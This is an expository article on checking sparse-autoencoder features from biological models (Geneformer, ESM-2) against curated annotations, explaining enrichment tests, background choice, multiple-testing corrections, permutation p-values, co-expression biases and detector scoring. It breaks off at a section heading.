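# Checking interpretability findings against external ground truth

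## How recovered features are compared with outside annotations

Interpretability researchers study which patterns in a trained neural network's internal numbers correspond to which things in the world, and how the network combines those patterns into an output. Much of the work concerns language models, but researchers now apply the same methods to models of proteins, DNA and the gene activity of single cells. They often support a finding by showing that it agrees with something established without the network, such as a list of genes that act together in cell division, or a binding site that a curator marked on a protein.

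Agreement between recovered features and outside annotations needs to be compared with a baseline. If half of a model's features match known biology, that may be remarkable, or it may be close to the match rate for arbitrary lists of genes. To tell which, readers need to know something about how researchers extract the features, who wrote the annotations, and what the statistical test assumes.

### Features, circuits and ablation

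A neural network turns its input into successive lists of numbers, called activations. A single number rarely corresponds to one recognisable thing. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that the network represents more concepts than it has numbers, so each concept is a direction across many numbers, which other concepts also use. Researchers train a small second network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to separate those directions.

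Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, describes a typical sparse autoencoder (SAE). It is applied to Geneformer, a network trained on the gene activity of about 30 million cells, which takes each cell as a list of genes ranked by activity. At every layer, Geneformer produces 1,152 numbers for each gene in the list. The SAE subtracts their average, multiplies the result by a learned matrix to get 4,608 scores, keeps the 32 largest and sets the rest to zero. A second learned matrix turns these scores back into 1,152 numbers. Training adjusts both matrices to minimize the squared difference between the original and rebuilt numbers.

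Each of the 4,608 columns of the second matrix is a direction, which interpretability researchers call a feature. The score is the feature's activation on that input, and the full set of features is the SAE's dictionary. Fewer than 1 percent of the features are active at any one position. This sparsity means a person may be able to interpret them, because a feature that is active for some genes and almost no others may have a subject that can be described. But the training objective contains only the reconstruction error and no biological information, so a good reconstruction is not evidence that the features mean anything.

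A circuit is a set of model components or features, and the causal links (edges) between them, that researchers believe performs some computation. An edge from one feature to another is a claim that changing the first would change the second.

Ablation is the standard way to test causal claims. It involves removing a feature or component from the running model and measuring how the output changes. Kendiukhov did this at layer 11 of Geneformer. He encoded the activations with the SAE, set one feature to zero, decoded the result, and ran the remaining layers on it in place of the original activations. He then compared the change in output at genes that belong to the feature's annotated function with the change at all other genes.

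The SAE at layer 11 explains 81.6 percent of the variance in the activations, so swapping in its reconstruction disturbs the model even when no feature is ablated. The fair comparison for an ablation is therefore the model with the intact reconstruction, not the untouched model. The replacement value also matters. Zero is a natural choice for a sparse feature, which is off most of the time. For an ordinary component that is always somewhat active, zero may be a value the later layers never received in training, so many experimenters use the component's average instead.

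### Why look outside the model

The quickest way to interpret a feature is to look at the inputs that activate it most and write a description. But people are very good at finding themes, and most lists of 20 genes will contain a few that a biologist can connect. The description is also based on the same activations it is supposed to explain. Database labels are better evidence because curators wrote them for other purposes and never saw the SAE.

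That independence can fail, though. *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026* (Aleksander, Balhoff and colleagues, 2025) describes a biology model, rBio, whose developers used the Gene Ontology as a source of reward during training. Agreement between rBio's features and the Gene Ontology would therefore not be an outside check. Protein databases have a related problem. *UniProt* (Bateman, Martin and colleagues, 2024) reports that a language model, ProtNLM, has supplied names for more than 28 million proteins previously labeled "uncharacterized". Comparing a protein model's features with those names partly means comparing one language model with another.

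### Where the labels come from

The Gene Ontology (GO) is the standard source for this kind of test. It consists of a structured vocabulary and a very large set of links between genes and its terms. Aleksander and colleagues count 39,906 terms, of which 25,699 name biological processes and the rest name molecular functions or places in the cell. The terms form a hierarchy in which a broad term includes all the genes of the narrower terms beneath it (Glass and Girvan, 2012, *Annotation Enrichment Analysis*). A single overlap of a few genes can therefore register several times, once for each nested term, and GO's users often complain about the long lists of near-identical terms that result.

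Each Gene Ontology (GO) annotation links one gene product to one term and cites its evidence. Curators drew about 1.1 million annotations from experiments reported in over 185,000 publications. Other annotations are inferred, for example by modeling how a gene family evolved and assigning a studied gene's function to its relatives. Direct experiments cover 68 percent of human protein-coding genes, and reviewed evolutionary inferences cover 84 percent. The vocabulary also changes. Over about three years, the GO consortium added 768 terms and removed 4,173, so a feature could gain or lose its match between releases without any change in the model.

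Reactome is smaller and more detailed. Expert curators describe human biology one molecular reaction at a time and group the reactions into pathways, and outside reviewers verify their work. Ragueneau, Gong and colleagues (2025) report in *The Reactome Knowledgebase 2026* that the September 2025 version holds 2,825 pathways and 11,630 human gene products, which they say is still only a fraction of human molecular physiology. They also checked the database's references for retracted papers and found 62 among 39,806. They reviewed the 90 affected reactions, removed 18 and revised 66. If that is representative, outright error is a much smaller problem for such a database than incompleteness.

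KEGG consists of pathway maps that its staff draw by hand, and its own listing shows 588 of them. Each box on a map represents a group of corresponding genes across species, so that experimental evidence from particular organisms can apply to others, according to KEGG's *README for the "pathway" subdirectory*. Software then generates the version for each organism (KEGG, *Pathway map*). A human gene can therefore be on a map because of an experiment in another species.

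Swiss-Prot is the reviewed part of UniProt, the main protein database. It matters for protein models because many of its labels apply to particular stretches or single positions of a protein. An expert curator adds and evaluates the content of every record, though some of that content is computationally predicted. Automated systems annotate the unreviewed part, TrEMBL. Bateman and colleagues report that about 17 percent of curated proteins have marked metal-binding positions, compared with 3 percent of unreviewed ones, and they treat the gap as a sign that some sites remain to be found. A feature that fires on a real but unmarked site will be counted as wrong.

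TRRUST records which transcription factors (proteins that turn genes up or down) regulate which target genes. Han, Shim and colleagues (2015) used text-mining software to find relevant sentences in about 20 million abstracts, then curated the results by hand. Their first release had 8,015 interactions between 748 transcription factor genes and 1,975 other genes, or about 11 targets per factor. A match with a TRRUST entry supports a stronger claim than a shared GO term does, because the entry identifies which gene regulates the other, while two genes can take part in the same process without either controlling the other.

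### The enrichment test

Suppose 3 of a feature's 20 most strongly activated genes carry a particular GO term. The enrichment test gives the probability that 3 or more would carry it if the 20 genes were drawn at random.

The calculation needs four numbers. N is the size of the background set, the genes from which the list could have come. K is how many background genes carry the term. The list has n genes, and k of them carry the term. The probability then follows from the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement:

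p = Σ C(K, i) × C(N − K, n − i) / C(N, n), summed from i = k up to the smaller of n and K

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Each element of the sum is the chance of drawing exactly i genes with the term, and the sum includes the observed overlap and every larger one. This is the same computation as a one-sided Fisher's exact test, which is the name most papers use.

If 200 of 20,000 background genes (roughly the number of protein-coding genes in the human genome) are annotated with a term, a random list of 20 genes would contain 20 × 200 / 20,000 = 0.2 of them on average. A list with three has 15 times that number, and the probability of drawing three or more by chance is p = 0.00099.

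Suppose the cells in the experiment express only 2,000 genes, 150 of which carry the term. (A term keeps a larger share of its genes than the background does if it describes something most cells need, such as making proteins.) The average for a random list then rises to 1.5, so three genes with the term is only twice the average, and the p-value becomes 0.185.

| Genes with the term among the top 20 | Probability, background of 20,000 with 200 in the term | Probability, background of 2,000 with 150 in the term |
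|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.818 | 0.209 |
| 1 | 0.165 | 0.342 |
| 2 | 0.016 | 0.264 |
| 3 or more | 0.00099 | 0.185 |

The feature and its 20 genes are the same in both columns, but p differs by a factor of almost 190. With the whole genome as background, the test mostly detects that this kind of cell expresses those genes, which was true of every gene that could have made the list. A gene that never appears in the model's input cannot be among a feature's top genes, so N should not include it.

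The smaller background is plausible. The cells Kendiukhov ran through Geneformer averaged 2,028 genes each. Different cells express somewhat different genes, so the pool across all 2,000 cells must be larger, and the right N for his features lies between the values in the two columns. In his methods section, he specifies the top 20 genes, the one-sided Fisher test and the significance threshold, but he doesn't name a background set, so it is hard to say how much his annotation rates depend on that choice.

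As Glass and Girvan stress, Fisher's test also assumes that every background gene is equally likely to enter the list. This assumption is doubtful when some genes are annotated with many more terms than others.

### Testing thousands of terms at once

Researchers usually test a feature against every term in the database. With 1,000 terms, an arbitrary list of genes should produce about 50 p-values below 0.05 and about one as low as 0.001, if the p-values are well calibrated. This makes the three-gene overlap in the example much less impressive.

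The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, so with 1,000 tests a result needs p below 0.05 / 1,000 = 0.00005. This limits the chance of even one false finding, but it discards many real ones. Most feature studies use the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which aims to limit the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of false findings among those declared significant. The procedure sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the p-value at rank i with i × q / m, where q is the chosen FDR limit, usually 0.05. It then finds the largest rank at which the p-value is at or below i × q / m and declares every result up to that rank significant. The FDR stays at or below q when the tests are independent, and also under some forms of positive dependence.

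In the example, p = 0.00099 fails if it is the smallest of 1,000 p-values, because the limit at rank 1 is 0.00005. At rank 20 the limit is 0.001, so it passes. Whether the same three genes count as a finding depends on how many other terms have low p-values, and in a hierarchy of nested terms, those low p-values may come from the same genes. With the large background, an overlap of four genes has a p-value of about 0.00004 and passes at any rank. The feature then counts as annotated even though 16 of its top 20 genes are not listed under the term.

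A false discovery rate (FDR) of 5 percent applies to pairs of one feature and one term, but the main reported figure is usually the annotation rate, the share of features with at least one significant term. The error rate among annotated features can be several times the nominal FDR, because true pairs tend to be concentrated in the same features while false pairs tend to fall on separate ones. Suppose 100 features each have 10 genuine terms, and 50 other features each pick up one false term. Of the 1,050 significant pairs, 50 are false, or 4.8 percent, which is within the limit. Yet 50 of the 150 annotated features, a third of them, have no real annotation.

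The number of features annotated by chance also depends on whether the researcher corrects for multiple testing within each feature or across the whole dictionary. If every feature were an arbitrary gene list and the correction were applied feature by feature, up to 5 percent of the features would still be annotated, or about 230 in a dictionary of 4,608. This is the chance figure to subtract from a claim that half the features are annotated, provided the background is right and the equal-chance assumption holds. If either condition fails, the figure could be much higher and can only be estimated by simulation.

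### Permutation p-values

Many statistics have no convenient formula for how they are distributed by chance. Examples include the best match between a label and any of the thousands of features in a dictionary, and the share of a circuit's edges that join two genes with a common term. For these, researchers shuffle the labels at random, which breaks the link under test but leaves the rest of the data unchanged, and then recompute the statistic. If they do this B times and b of the shuffles give a value at least as large as the real one, the p-value is (b + 1) / (B + 1).

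The added ones are necessary because the real value also has a place in the ranking. If the labels have no connection with the features, the real value is one more draw from the same distribution as the shuffled values, so it is equally likely to hold any of the B + 1 places. The chance that b or fewer shuffles beat it is then (b + 1) / (B + 1). *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) shows that the more intuitive formula, b / B, is a reasonable estimate of a tail probability but a bad p-value. It can equal zero, and under the null hypothesis it does so with probability 1 / (B + 1).

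For example, in a study of 30,000 genes with 1,000 permutations each, about 30 genes will get a p-value of exactly zero even if no gene has any real effect. No correction for multiple testing can remove these false positives, because zero is below every threshold.

*Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) gives the conditions under which the formula is exact. Essentially, the shuffles must differ from one another and from the original arrangement. Most software draws shuffles independently and may repeat one, in which case (b + 1) / (B + 1) is slightly too large. Phipson and Smyth put the excess at about 2 percent for a p-value of 0.05 when 1,000 distinct values are possible. For data with thousands of genes, there are so many possible arrangements that the excess is negligible.

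The formula also limits how small a permutation test's p-value can be. With 1,000 shuffles, it cannot be smaller than 1/1,001. Testing 4,608 features with Benjamini-Hochberg at 5 percent would require at least 92,159 shuffles for one feature to be significant if no others were. When a paper reports no significant features after 1,000 shuffles, the reason may simply be that the test used too few.

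### Precision, recall and F1

An enrichment test suits a feature that researchers can summarise as a list of genes. When a feature activates at particular positions in a protein or a text, they more often treat it as a detector. They pick a threshold, count the feature as firing wherever its activation exceeds that threshold, and compare those positions with the labelled ones.

Precision is the share of a feature's firing positions that carry the label. Recall is the share of labelled positions where the feature fires. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only if both are high. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 positions carry a label and a feature fires at 500 positions, 400 of them labelled. Precision is then 0.8, recall is 0.4 and F1 is 0.53.

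The F1 score expected by chance depends on how common the label is. A feature that fires everywhere has perfect recall, and its precision equals the label's frequency. The label in the example occurs at 1 percent of positions, so such a feature would have an F1 of 0.02, and 0.53 is far above that. For a label that covers half of all positions, firing everywhere scores 0.67. An F1 of 0.6 is therefore good evidence for a rare binding site but no evidence for a label that covers half of all positions. Researchers also usually try several thresholds on thousands of features and report the best result, which makes high scores by chance more likely. The appropriate null is the result of running the same search on shuffled labels.

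An incomplete database can make a feature's measured precision too low, because the feature may fire at real binding sites that no curator has marked. A low F1 score may therefore result from a poor feature or an incomplete database, and sometimes only a new laboratory experiment can determine which.

### Three questions to put to a match

Enrichment and permutation tests check whether a feature matches an annotation better than chance, and their results depend mostly on the choice of background and shuffling scheme. Matched controls also show how much of the agreement comes from the feature being active at all. These controls are features that fire as often and as strongly as the one of interest but lack the property claimed for it.

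Features can match annotations far more often than chance even if training contributed nothing to the match. Genes whose expression rises and falls together across cells often share a function, and that pattern is already in the data. A network with random weights will preserve some of it, so an SAE could recover sensible-looking groups of genes from a model that has learned nothing. To test for this, researchers can run the same analysis on an untrained copy of the network and compare annotation rates. Kendiukhov reports no such run. A second test keeps the trained network but replaces the SAE's directions with random ones, which separates what the SAE contributed from what any set of directions would pick up.

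Ablating a feature can reveal whether the model uses the information it encodes. A database comparison can't, however strong the match, because information can be present in a network's activations without affecting anything downstream. Kendiukhov ablated 50 features, all chosen because they were richly annotated, which can bias the result (annotation-selection bias). The measurements provide little evidence about the thousands of other features in the layer. They also leave open whether the effect depends on the annotated function or would occur with any strongly active feature. Ablating other features of similar strength and measuring the change at the same genes could test this.

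## Gene-set enrichment and the choice of null in genomics

Biologists were running enrichment tests long before anyone extracted features from a neural network. A typical experiment measures the activity, or expression, of thousands of genes in two groups of people, such as patients and healthy volunteers. It produces a long list of differentially expressed genes, meaning genes whose activity differs between the groups. A thousand gene names are hard to interpret one at a time, so researchers run an enrichment test on the list for each GO category. The usual version of this test can give tiny p-values even when the data contain no effect.

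### Competitive and self-contained tests

Goeman and Bühlmann (2007), in *Analyzing gene expression data in terms of gene sets*, trace the problem to two choices, one of which is the null hypothesis. A competitive test compares a gene set with all the other genes, under the null hypothesis that genes in the set are differentially expressed no more often than the rest. A self-contained test uses only the genes in the set, under the null hypothesis that none of them is differentially expressed.

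These tests can give different results. Thousands of genes may differ between tumours and healthy tissue, so almost every gene set could be significant under a self-contained test. A competitive test would identify only the sets that differ more than the rest, which is often what the biologist wants to know.

The other choice is whether to shuffle genes or samples. Shuffling genes means comparing the real set with random sets of the same size. Fisher's exact test does this implicitly, because its hypergeometric formula describes drawing genes at random without replacement. Shuffling samples means randomly reassigning the labels "patient" and "healthy" among the people, recomputing every gene's difference between the groups, and counting how many genes in the set now make the list. Each person keeps all their own measurements, so genes that rise and fall together still do so in the shuffled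 data.

The choice also affects what the p-value means. A p-value describes what would happen if someone repeated the experiment many times. With shuffled samples, a repeat means measuring the same genes in new people, whereas with shuffled genes it means measuring new genes in the same people, which no one does in practice. Goeman and Bühlmann cite a method whose developers claimed it could produce statistically meaningful results without any replication. That is true in the urn model, where the sample size is the number of genes, but the resulting p-value can't be used to infer whether the result would hold for another pair of people.

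### Why correlated genes break the gene-shuffling test

The most serious problem is that a gene-shuffling test assumes genes are independent, so that one gene's presence on the list has no bearing on another's. Suppose a set has n genes, each has a probability q of making the list by accident, and c is the correlation between any two genes' presence on it. The variance of the number that make the list is then:

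n × q × (1 − q) × [1 + (n − 1) × c]

If each of 100 genes has a 5 percent chance of being on the list, the expected number on it is 5. If the genes are independent, the standard deviation is about 2.2, and 12 genes would be surprising. If c is only 0.1, the variance is 10.9 times as large and the standard deviation is 7.2, so 12 genes would be ordinary. The expected number is 5 in both cases, so comparing the overlap with its average does not reveal the problem.

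Goeman and Bühlmann measured the effect by simulation. Each simulated dataset had 10,000 genes in 100 sets of 100, and two groups of 10 people. No gene truly differed between the groups, but genes in the same set were correlated. They ran 5,000 datasets at each level of correlation, for 500,000 tests per level. The table gives the share of sets that were significant.

| Correlation within a set | Threshold 0.05 | Threshold 0.001 | Threshold 0.000001 |
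|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.032 | 0.00058 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.058 | 0.0070 | 0.00058 |
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.049 | 0.018 |
| 0.7 | 0.15 | 0.097 | 0.058 |

At the 0.05 threshold, the error rate is at most about three times what it should be, but at a threshold of one in a million, a correlation of 0.5 produces 18,000 times as many significant sets as there should be. The errors matter most at very small p-values because researchers who test thousands of terms rely on them. A correction for multiple testing cannot remove these errors.

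Goeman and Bühlmann recommend self-contained tests that shuffle samples. They warn that the same problem arises when researchers use the hypergeometric test to look for a GO term in a cluster of genes. Interpretability researchers do something similar with a feature's top genes.

### Random brain maps

The clearest demonstration on real data comes from neuroscience. Public atlases record the expression of almost every gene across regions of the mouse and human brain. Researchers correlate each gene's expression map with a phenotype, meaning any other property that varies across the brain, such as the density of a cell type. They then average the correlations within each GO category and compare each average with those of random gene sets.

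Fulcher, Arnatkeviciute and Fornito (2021), in *Overcoming false-positive gene-category enrichment*, noticed that studies of very different phenotypes kept reporting the same gene categories. They surveyed 76 published analyses, 60 on humans and 16 on mice. The most common category was "chemical synaptic transmission", which researchers had linked to phenotypes including mouse brain wiring and cortical thinning in human adolescents. A category that broad could plausibly be involved in all of these, but the method could also favour it whatever the phenotype.

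To find out, they replaced the phenotype with 10,000 random maps, each giving every brain region an independent random number. They ran the usual analysis on each map with a false discovery rate (FDR) limit of 5 percent and recorded how often each category was significant. For comparison, they repeated the analysis after shuffling each gene's expression across regions separately, which removes the correlations between genes. They also tried random maps with spatial autocorrelation, where nearby regions tend to have similar values, as is common in real brain measurements.

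| Maps and expression data | Average rate per category (mouse, human) | Highest rate for any category (mouse, human) |
|---|---|---|
| Random maps, shuffled expression | 0.002%, 0.002% | 0.03%, 0.03% |
| Random maps, real expression | 1.5%, 1.0% | 23%, 25% |
| Spatially autocorrelated random maps, real expression | 2.8%, 2.2% | 37%, 36% |

An average of 1.5 percent is high for results already corrected for multiple testing. When there is nothing to find, an FDR limit of 5 percent means that at most 5 percent of maps should have any significant category. In the mouse data, a single category was significant for 23 percent of maps.

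That category was "regulation of synaptic plasticity". In the mouse, "learning" came out significant for 20 percent of random maps, and "respiratory electron transport chain", which concerns how cells produce energy, for 19 percent. The categories that match random maps most often generally concern neurons, metabolism and behaviour, so a neuroscientist would find these false positives believable. Fulcher and colleagues also found that the more often a category matched random maps, the more likely it was to appear in the published literature. A plausible match is therefore weak evidence, although this doesn't show that any particular published finding is wrong, since these categories may also be involved in more real phenomena.

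The main cause is co-expression, meaning that some genes have similar expression patterns. If a random map correlates with one gene in a tightly co-expressed category, it will correlate with most of the others too, and the category's average will be extreme. A random set of genes doesn't share an expression pattern, so its average stays near the middle. Fulcher and colleagues compared two categories of the same size. "Zymogen activation", whose genes have dissimilar expression patterns, matched 0.07 percent of random maps, while "regulation of dendritic spine morphogenesis", whose genes are strongly co-expressed, matched 13 percent. The average correlation within the most co-expressed categories is around 0.3 to 0.4, roughly the level at which error rates start to rise in Goeman and Bühlmann's simulation.

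Spatial autocorrelation affects categories more unevenly. Most categories matched fewer of the spatially autocorrelated maps than of the purely random ones, but the average rose because a minority matched far more. These were mainly categories whose genes vary across the brain at a similar scale to the maps. In the mouse, the rate rose from 6.5 to 26.2 percent for "dopamine receptor signaling pathway" and fell from 20.1 to 10.7 percent for "ATP metabolic process".

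### A null over whole phenotypes

Fulcher and colleagues propose randomising the phenotype instead of the genes. They compute a gene category's average correlation with the real phenotype, then with thousands of random phenotype maps, and check whether the real value is extreme among the random ones. Because the category's genes and their co-expression stay the same throughout, co-expression can no longer create significance by itself. They also account for spatial autocorrelation by using random maps that have it.

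They applied this to 14 analyses of real phenotypes in mouse and human cortex. Nine had significant categories against random genes, one against random maps, and none against spatially autocorrelated random maps. For example, the link between "aerobic respiration" and the density of oligodendrocytes (cells that insulate nerve fibres) had uncorrected p-values of 0.0000005, 0.01 and 0.06 under the three nulls. Some of the findings that lost significance were odd, such as a link between the density of neurons in the mouse cortex and "regulation of kidney development".

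Some of those phenotypes may still be related to a category despite the count of zero. The mouse cortex data cover only 38 regions, and a null that treats regions as the sample has much less power than one that treats thousands of genes as the sample. But given this result, the original p-values cannot be used as evidence of a relationship.

The random-gene null is sometimes stricter than the phenotype null. For the density of inhibitory neurons in the mouse cortex, 149 categories were significant against random maps and 8 against random genes. This phenotype follows a dominant pattern in cortical gene expression, so many genes correlate with it. Most categories therefore correlate with it better than with a random map, but no better than random genes do.

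Cao, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling the molecular relevance of brain phenotypes*, found an extreme form of this when they tested 1,000 simulated brain maps against 500 random gene sets. With one common test statistic, the average absolute correlation, 13 maps matched all 500 gene sets when compared with randomised maps. A researcher with one of those 13 maps would find every category in the database significant, and could mistake each for a specific discovery. Such maps were uncommon, and a 5 percent test allows 50 false matches per 1,000 maps for any one gene set. Cao and colleagues suggest choosing the statistic to suit the null, or comparing the gene set with random sets whose genes are equally co-expressed.

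### Genes with many annotations

Uneven annotation also makes Fisher's test unreliable. Glass and Girvan counted 656,783 links between 15,213 human genes and 10,192 biological process terms, including those that broad terms inherit from narrower ones. The average gene has 43.2 terms, but some have many more. A gene with twice as many terms is about twice as likely to belong to any given term, so a list of heavily annotated genes will overlap with almost every term.

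For a list of 200 genes that average 65 terms each, and a term with 500 genes, the expected overlap under Fisher's test is 200 × 500 / 15,213, or 6.6 genes. But the list has 200 × 65 = 13,000 of the 656,783 gene-term links, so the expected overlap from annotation counts alone is 13,000 × 500 / 656,783, or 9.9 genes. The probability of an overlap of 16 or more is roughly 1 in 1,000 under Fisher's test, but about 4 in 100 after accounting for annotation counts.

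Glass and Girvan ran Fisher's test on 200 random sets of 200 genes, chosen so that the sets averaged from 21 to 65 annotation terms per gene. In about 10,000 tests on an arbitrary list, the smallest p-value should be around 0.0001. It was near 0.001 for the least annotated sets, so the test was too strict for them, and near 0.000001 for the most annotated sets, where the test was too lenient.

Their alternative, Annotation Enrichment Analysis, treats GO as a bipartite graph, which is a network with genes on one side, terms on the other, and links only between the two sides. It takes a gene set and a branch of GO (a term and everything beneath it) and proceeds as follows:

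1. Count the links attached to the gene set, the links attached to the branch, and the links that join the two.
2. Put all genes in random order and take them from the top until they have about as many links as the real gene set.
3. Do the same with terms until they have about as many links as the real branch.
4. Count the links between these random genes and random terms.
5. Repeat thousands of times. The p-value is the share of repeats with at least as many joining links as the real pair.

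A more familiar way to hold annotation counts fixed is degree-preserving randomisation, where a node's degree is its number of links. The researcher picks two links at random, say gene A to term X and gene B to term Y, and replaces them with A to Y and B to X, provided neither new link already exists. After many swaps the connections are random, but every gene and term has as many links as before. In GO, this would create impossible annotations, such as a gene that belongs to a narrow term but not to the broader term above it. Glass and Girvan preserve the hierarchy by keeping every link and randomising only which genes and terms they select.

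On the random gene sets, their method gave p-values that were close to uniform, as expected by chance, whatever the level of annotation. They then examined 309 published gene signatures, which are lists of genes that experimenters have associated with a condition, mostly a cancer or a type of stem cell. All but four had more annotations per gene than average, and 99 had more than any of the random sets.

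They also built fake categories by pooling random GO terms until the pool covered as many genes as a real branch. Fisher's test found almost as many significant matches between the signatures and these fake categories as with the real ones. Annotation Enrichment Analysis found fewer matches with the real categories and none with the fake ones. The method does not solve the problem Fulcher and colleagues found, because it still draws its comparison genes independently. A gene set can therefore have an unusually large overlap just because its genes are tightly co-expressed.

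Genes can have many annotations because they do many things, but also because researchers study them more. Phan, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *A longitudinal analysis of function annotations of the human proteome reveals consistently high biases*, measured how unevenly the literature covers human proteins. They divided each publication among the proteins it mentions, so a protein with 4 of a paper's 10 protein mentions gets 0.4 of a publication. By 2022 the mean was 277.1 publications per protein and the median was 34.2. The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when every protein has the same number of publications and approaches 1 when one protein has them all, was 0.85, down from 0.87 in 2013.

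*Gene annotation bias impedes biomedical research* (Haynes, Tomczak and Khatri, 2018) argues that the imbalance sustains itself because researchers follow up richly annotated genes over those with the strongest molecular data. This could help explain why nearly all the published signatures were above average.

### What this means for a feature's top genes

A model trained on the gene activity of cells has to learn which genes are active together, so the genes that most strongly activate one of its features will usually be co-expressed. The annotation rates reported for Geneformer are based on Fisher's test, which gives significant results too often for co-expressed genes.

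Fisher's test can be very lenient when genes are co-expressed. In the earlier case of 20 top genes, a background of 20,000 and a term with 200 genes, suppose that genes come in co-expressed blocks of four that always appear together, both in features and in GO terms. A feature that picks five blocks at random then has a 4.9 percent chance of including at least one of the term's 50 blocks, and so of overlapping the term by four or more genes. Fisher's test puts that probability at about 0.00004, which is more than a thousand times too small. Real co-expression is much looser than this, so the error will usually be smaller, but the test will still understate the probability.

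Someone defending the feature could reply that co-expressed genes often share a function. Cells tend to make the parts of a molecular complex at the same time, so if a feature's top genes are co-expressed and belong to the same GO category, the label may be correct. Fulcher and colleagues themselves attribute the high co-expression of neuronal and metabolic categories to their coordinated function. On this view, a null that accounts for co-expression removes part of the biology the test is supposed to detect.

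The reply is right about the label, but the co-expression was already in the expression data, and a simple clustering of the genes might have found the same group without a neural network. Whether that matters depends on the claim being made, and each null supports a different claim.

| What the feature's top genes are compared with | What a significant result supports |
|---|---|
| Random genes from the background set | These genes share the annotation more than unrelated genes do |
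| Random genes with similar numbers of annotations | The overlap is not just a result of the genes being well studied |
| Random groups of genes with similar co-expression | The genes share the annotation more than other co-expressed groups do |
| Genes that follow an arbitrary pattern across the same cells | The feature matches the annotation better than an arbitrary pattern in the same data would |

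The comparison with an arbitrary pattern is closest to Fulcher's phenotype null. A researcher would generate a random pattern of activity across the cells, list the 20 genes whose expression follows it most closely, run the same enrichment test, and repeat this with thousands of patterns. The share of lists with a significant term estimates how often co-expression alone can produce an annotation. Cells of the same type resemble one another, much as neighbouring brain regions do, so the random patterns should also vary by cell type if the feature does.

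*Coordinated cortical thickness alterations across six neurodevelopmental and psychiatric disorders* (2022) describes a study that used several of these nulls. The researchers first selected genes whose expression matched their brain maps better than it matched spatially autocorrelated random maps. They then compared that gene set with random sets of similar co-expression, and separately with random sets of genes that are especially active in the brain. If a model feature's genes passed the co-expression comparison, co-expression couldn't easily explain their match to a function. If they failed, the genes might still share the function, but the match would not be evidence that the model had learned more than which genes are active together.

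## Protein language model features checked against Swiss-Prot

A protein is a chain of amino acids of 20 standard types, and a protein language model learns from these chains much as a text model learns from sentences. ESM-2, the model used in most of this work, is trained to predict hidden amino acids, about 15 percent of the total, from the rest. Its training doesn't use Swiss-Prot's labels, so comparing the model's features with those labels is an external check.

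### Scoring a feature as a detector

*InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024) introduced a scoring method that several later papers reuse. The preprint, followed by a 2025 version in *Nature Methods*, covers the smallest ESM-2 model, which has six layers that each produce 320 numbers per amino acid. For each layer, Simon and Zou trained SAEs with 10,240 features on activations from 5 million proteins. The training objective penalizes total activation, which pushes most features to zero at any one position.

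For each layer, they trained 20 SAEs with different settings and kept the one whose features best matched Swiss-Prot on a small sample of proteins. They therefore used the labels to choose which SAE to study before they scored any individual feature.

For the main comparison, Simon and Zou drew 50,000 Swiss-Prot proteins at random. They rescaled each feature to run from 0 to 1 and counted it as firing wherever it exceeded a threshold of 0, 0.15, 0.5, 0.6 or 0.8. They compared the firing positions with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot's labels. Some concepts cover single amino acids, such as active sites, which take part in chemical reactions. Others cover whole domains, which are distinct structural or functional units of a protein and can be hundreds of amino acids long.

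### Counting recall by domain

The ordinary F1 score can underrate features that detect long domains. One InterPLM feature fires at two positions in tyrosine recombinase domains and nowhere else. It finds every such domain in the test proteins, but it fires at only 1.1 percent of the labelled amino acids, so its F1 is about 0.02. That score makes it look useless, although a biologist would probably call it a very good detector.

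Simon and Zou therefore compute precision per amino acid and recall per domain, counting a domain as found if the feature fires anywhere inside it. Suppose 40 proteins each contain one domain of 250 amino acids, which makes 10,000 labelled positions. A feature fires at two positions in each of 36 domains and at 18 positions outside the domains.

| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72 / 90 = 0.80 | 72 / 10,000 = 0.007 | 0.014 |
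| Domain-adjusted | 72 / 90 = 0.80 | 36 / 40 = 0.90 | 0.85 |

The adjustment makes recall much easier to achieve by chance. A feature that fires at a random 1 percent of positions has a 92 percent chance of firing at least once in a domain of 250 amino acids. For long domains, then, precision provides nearly all the evidence.

Simon and Zou count a feature as matching a concept if its F1 is above 0.5. With perfect recall, that only requires a precision above one third, so almost two thirds of the positions where the feature fires can lie outside the concept. That precision is still far above chance for a rare concept, but random firing could pass for a label that covers more than a third of all positions.

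Features that are broader than their label can also pass the threshold. Three InterPLM features count as matches for the beta barrel of TonB-dependent receptors, a barrel-shaped structure in proteins that bacteria use to take in nutrients. One has an F1 of 0.998 and is specific to those receptors. The other two, with F1 scores of 0.793 and 0.611, activate on beta barrels more generally.

### Features against neurons

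Simon and Zou applied the same scoring to the model's original 320 numbers per layer, which they call neurons, and to SAEs trained on a copy of the model with shuffled weights. The table gives the highest count for any layer.

| | SAE features | Neurons | SAE features, shuffled weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates per layer | 10,240 | 320 | 10,240 |
| Matches with F1 above 0.5 | 2,548 | 46 | 0 |
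| Matches per 100 candidates | 25 | 14 | 0 |
| Distinct concepts matched | 143 | 15 | 0 |

Simon and Zou consider the gap between 2,548 feature matches and 46 neuron matches strong evidence that the model stores concepts in superposition. But much of the gap comes from the SAE having 32 times as many features as there are neurons, and the match rate for features is less than twice the rate for neurons. Even 25 percent may be too high for the share of features that match, because Simon and Zou also report that Swiss-Prot concepts label less than 20 percent of features across layers. Their methods section describes counting pairs of a feature and a concept, which would allow one feature to contribute several matches.

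The number of distinct concepts is better evidence, since 143 is almost ten times 15. But a larger pool of candidates also tends to contain a closer match for each concept, whether or not the candidates are meaningful. A fairer comparison would use 10,240 arbitrary directions in the same trained network.

*RumiFold* (2026), which describes a language model that folds proteins and predicts their functions, includes a control of this kind. In that model, 13.7 percent of SAE features pass the labelling rule, compared with 1.1 percent of those in an untrained dictionary, so training the SAE accounts for most of the matches.

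### What shuffled weights rule out

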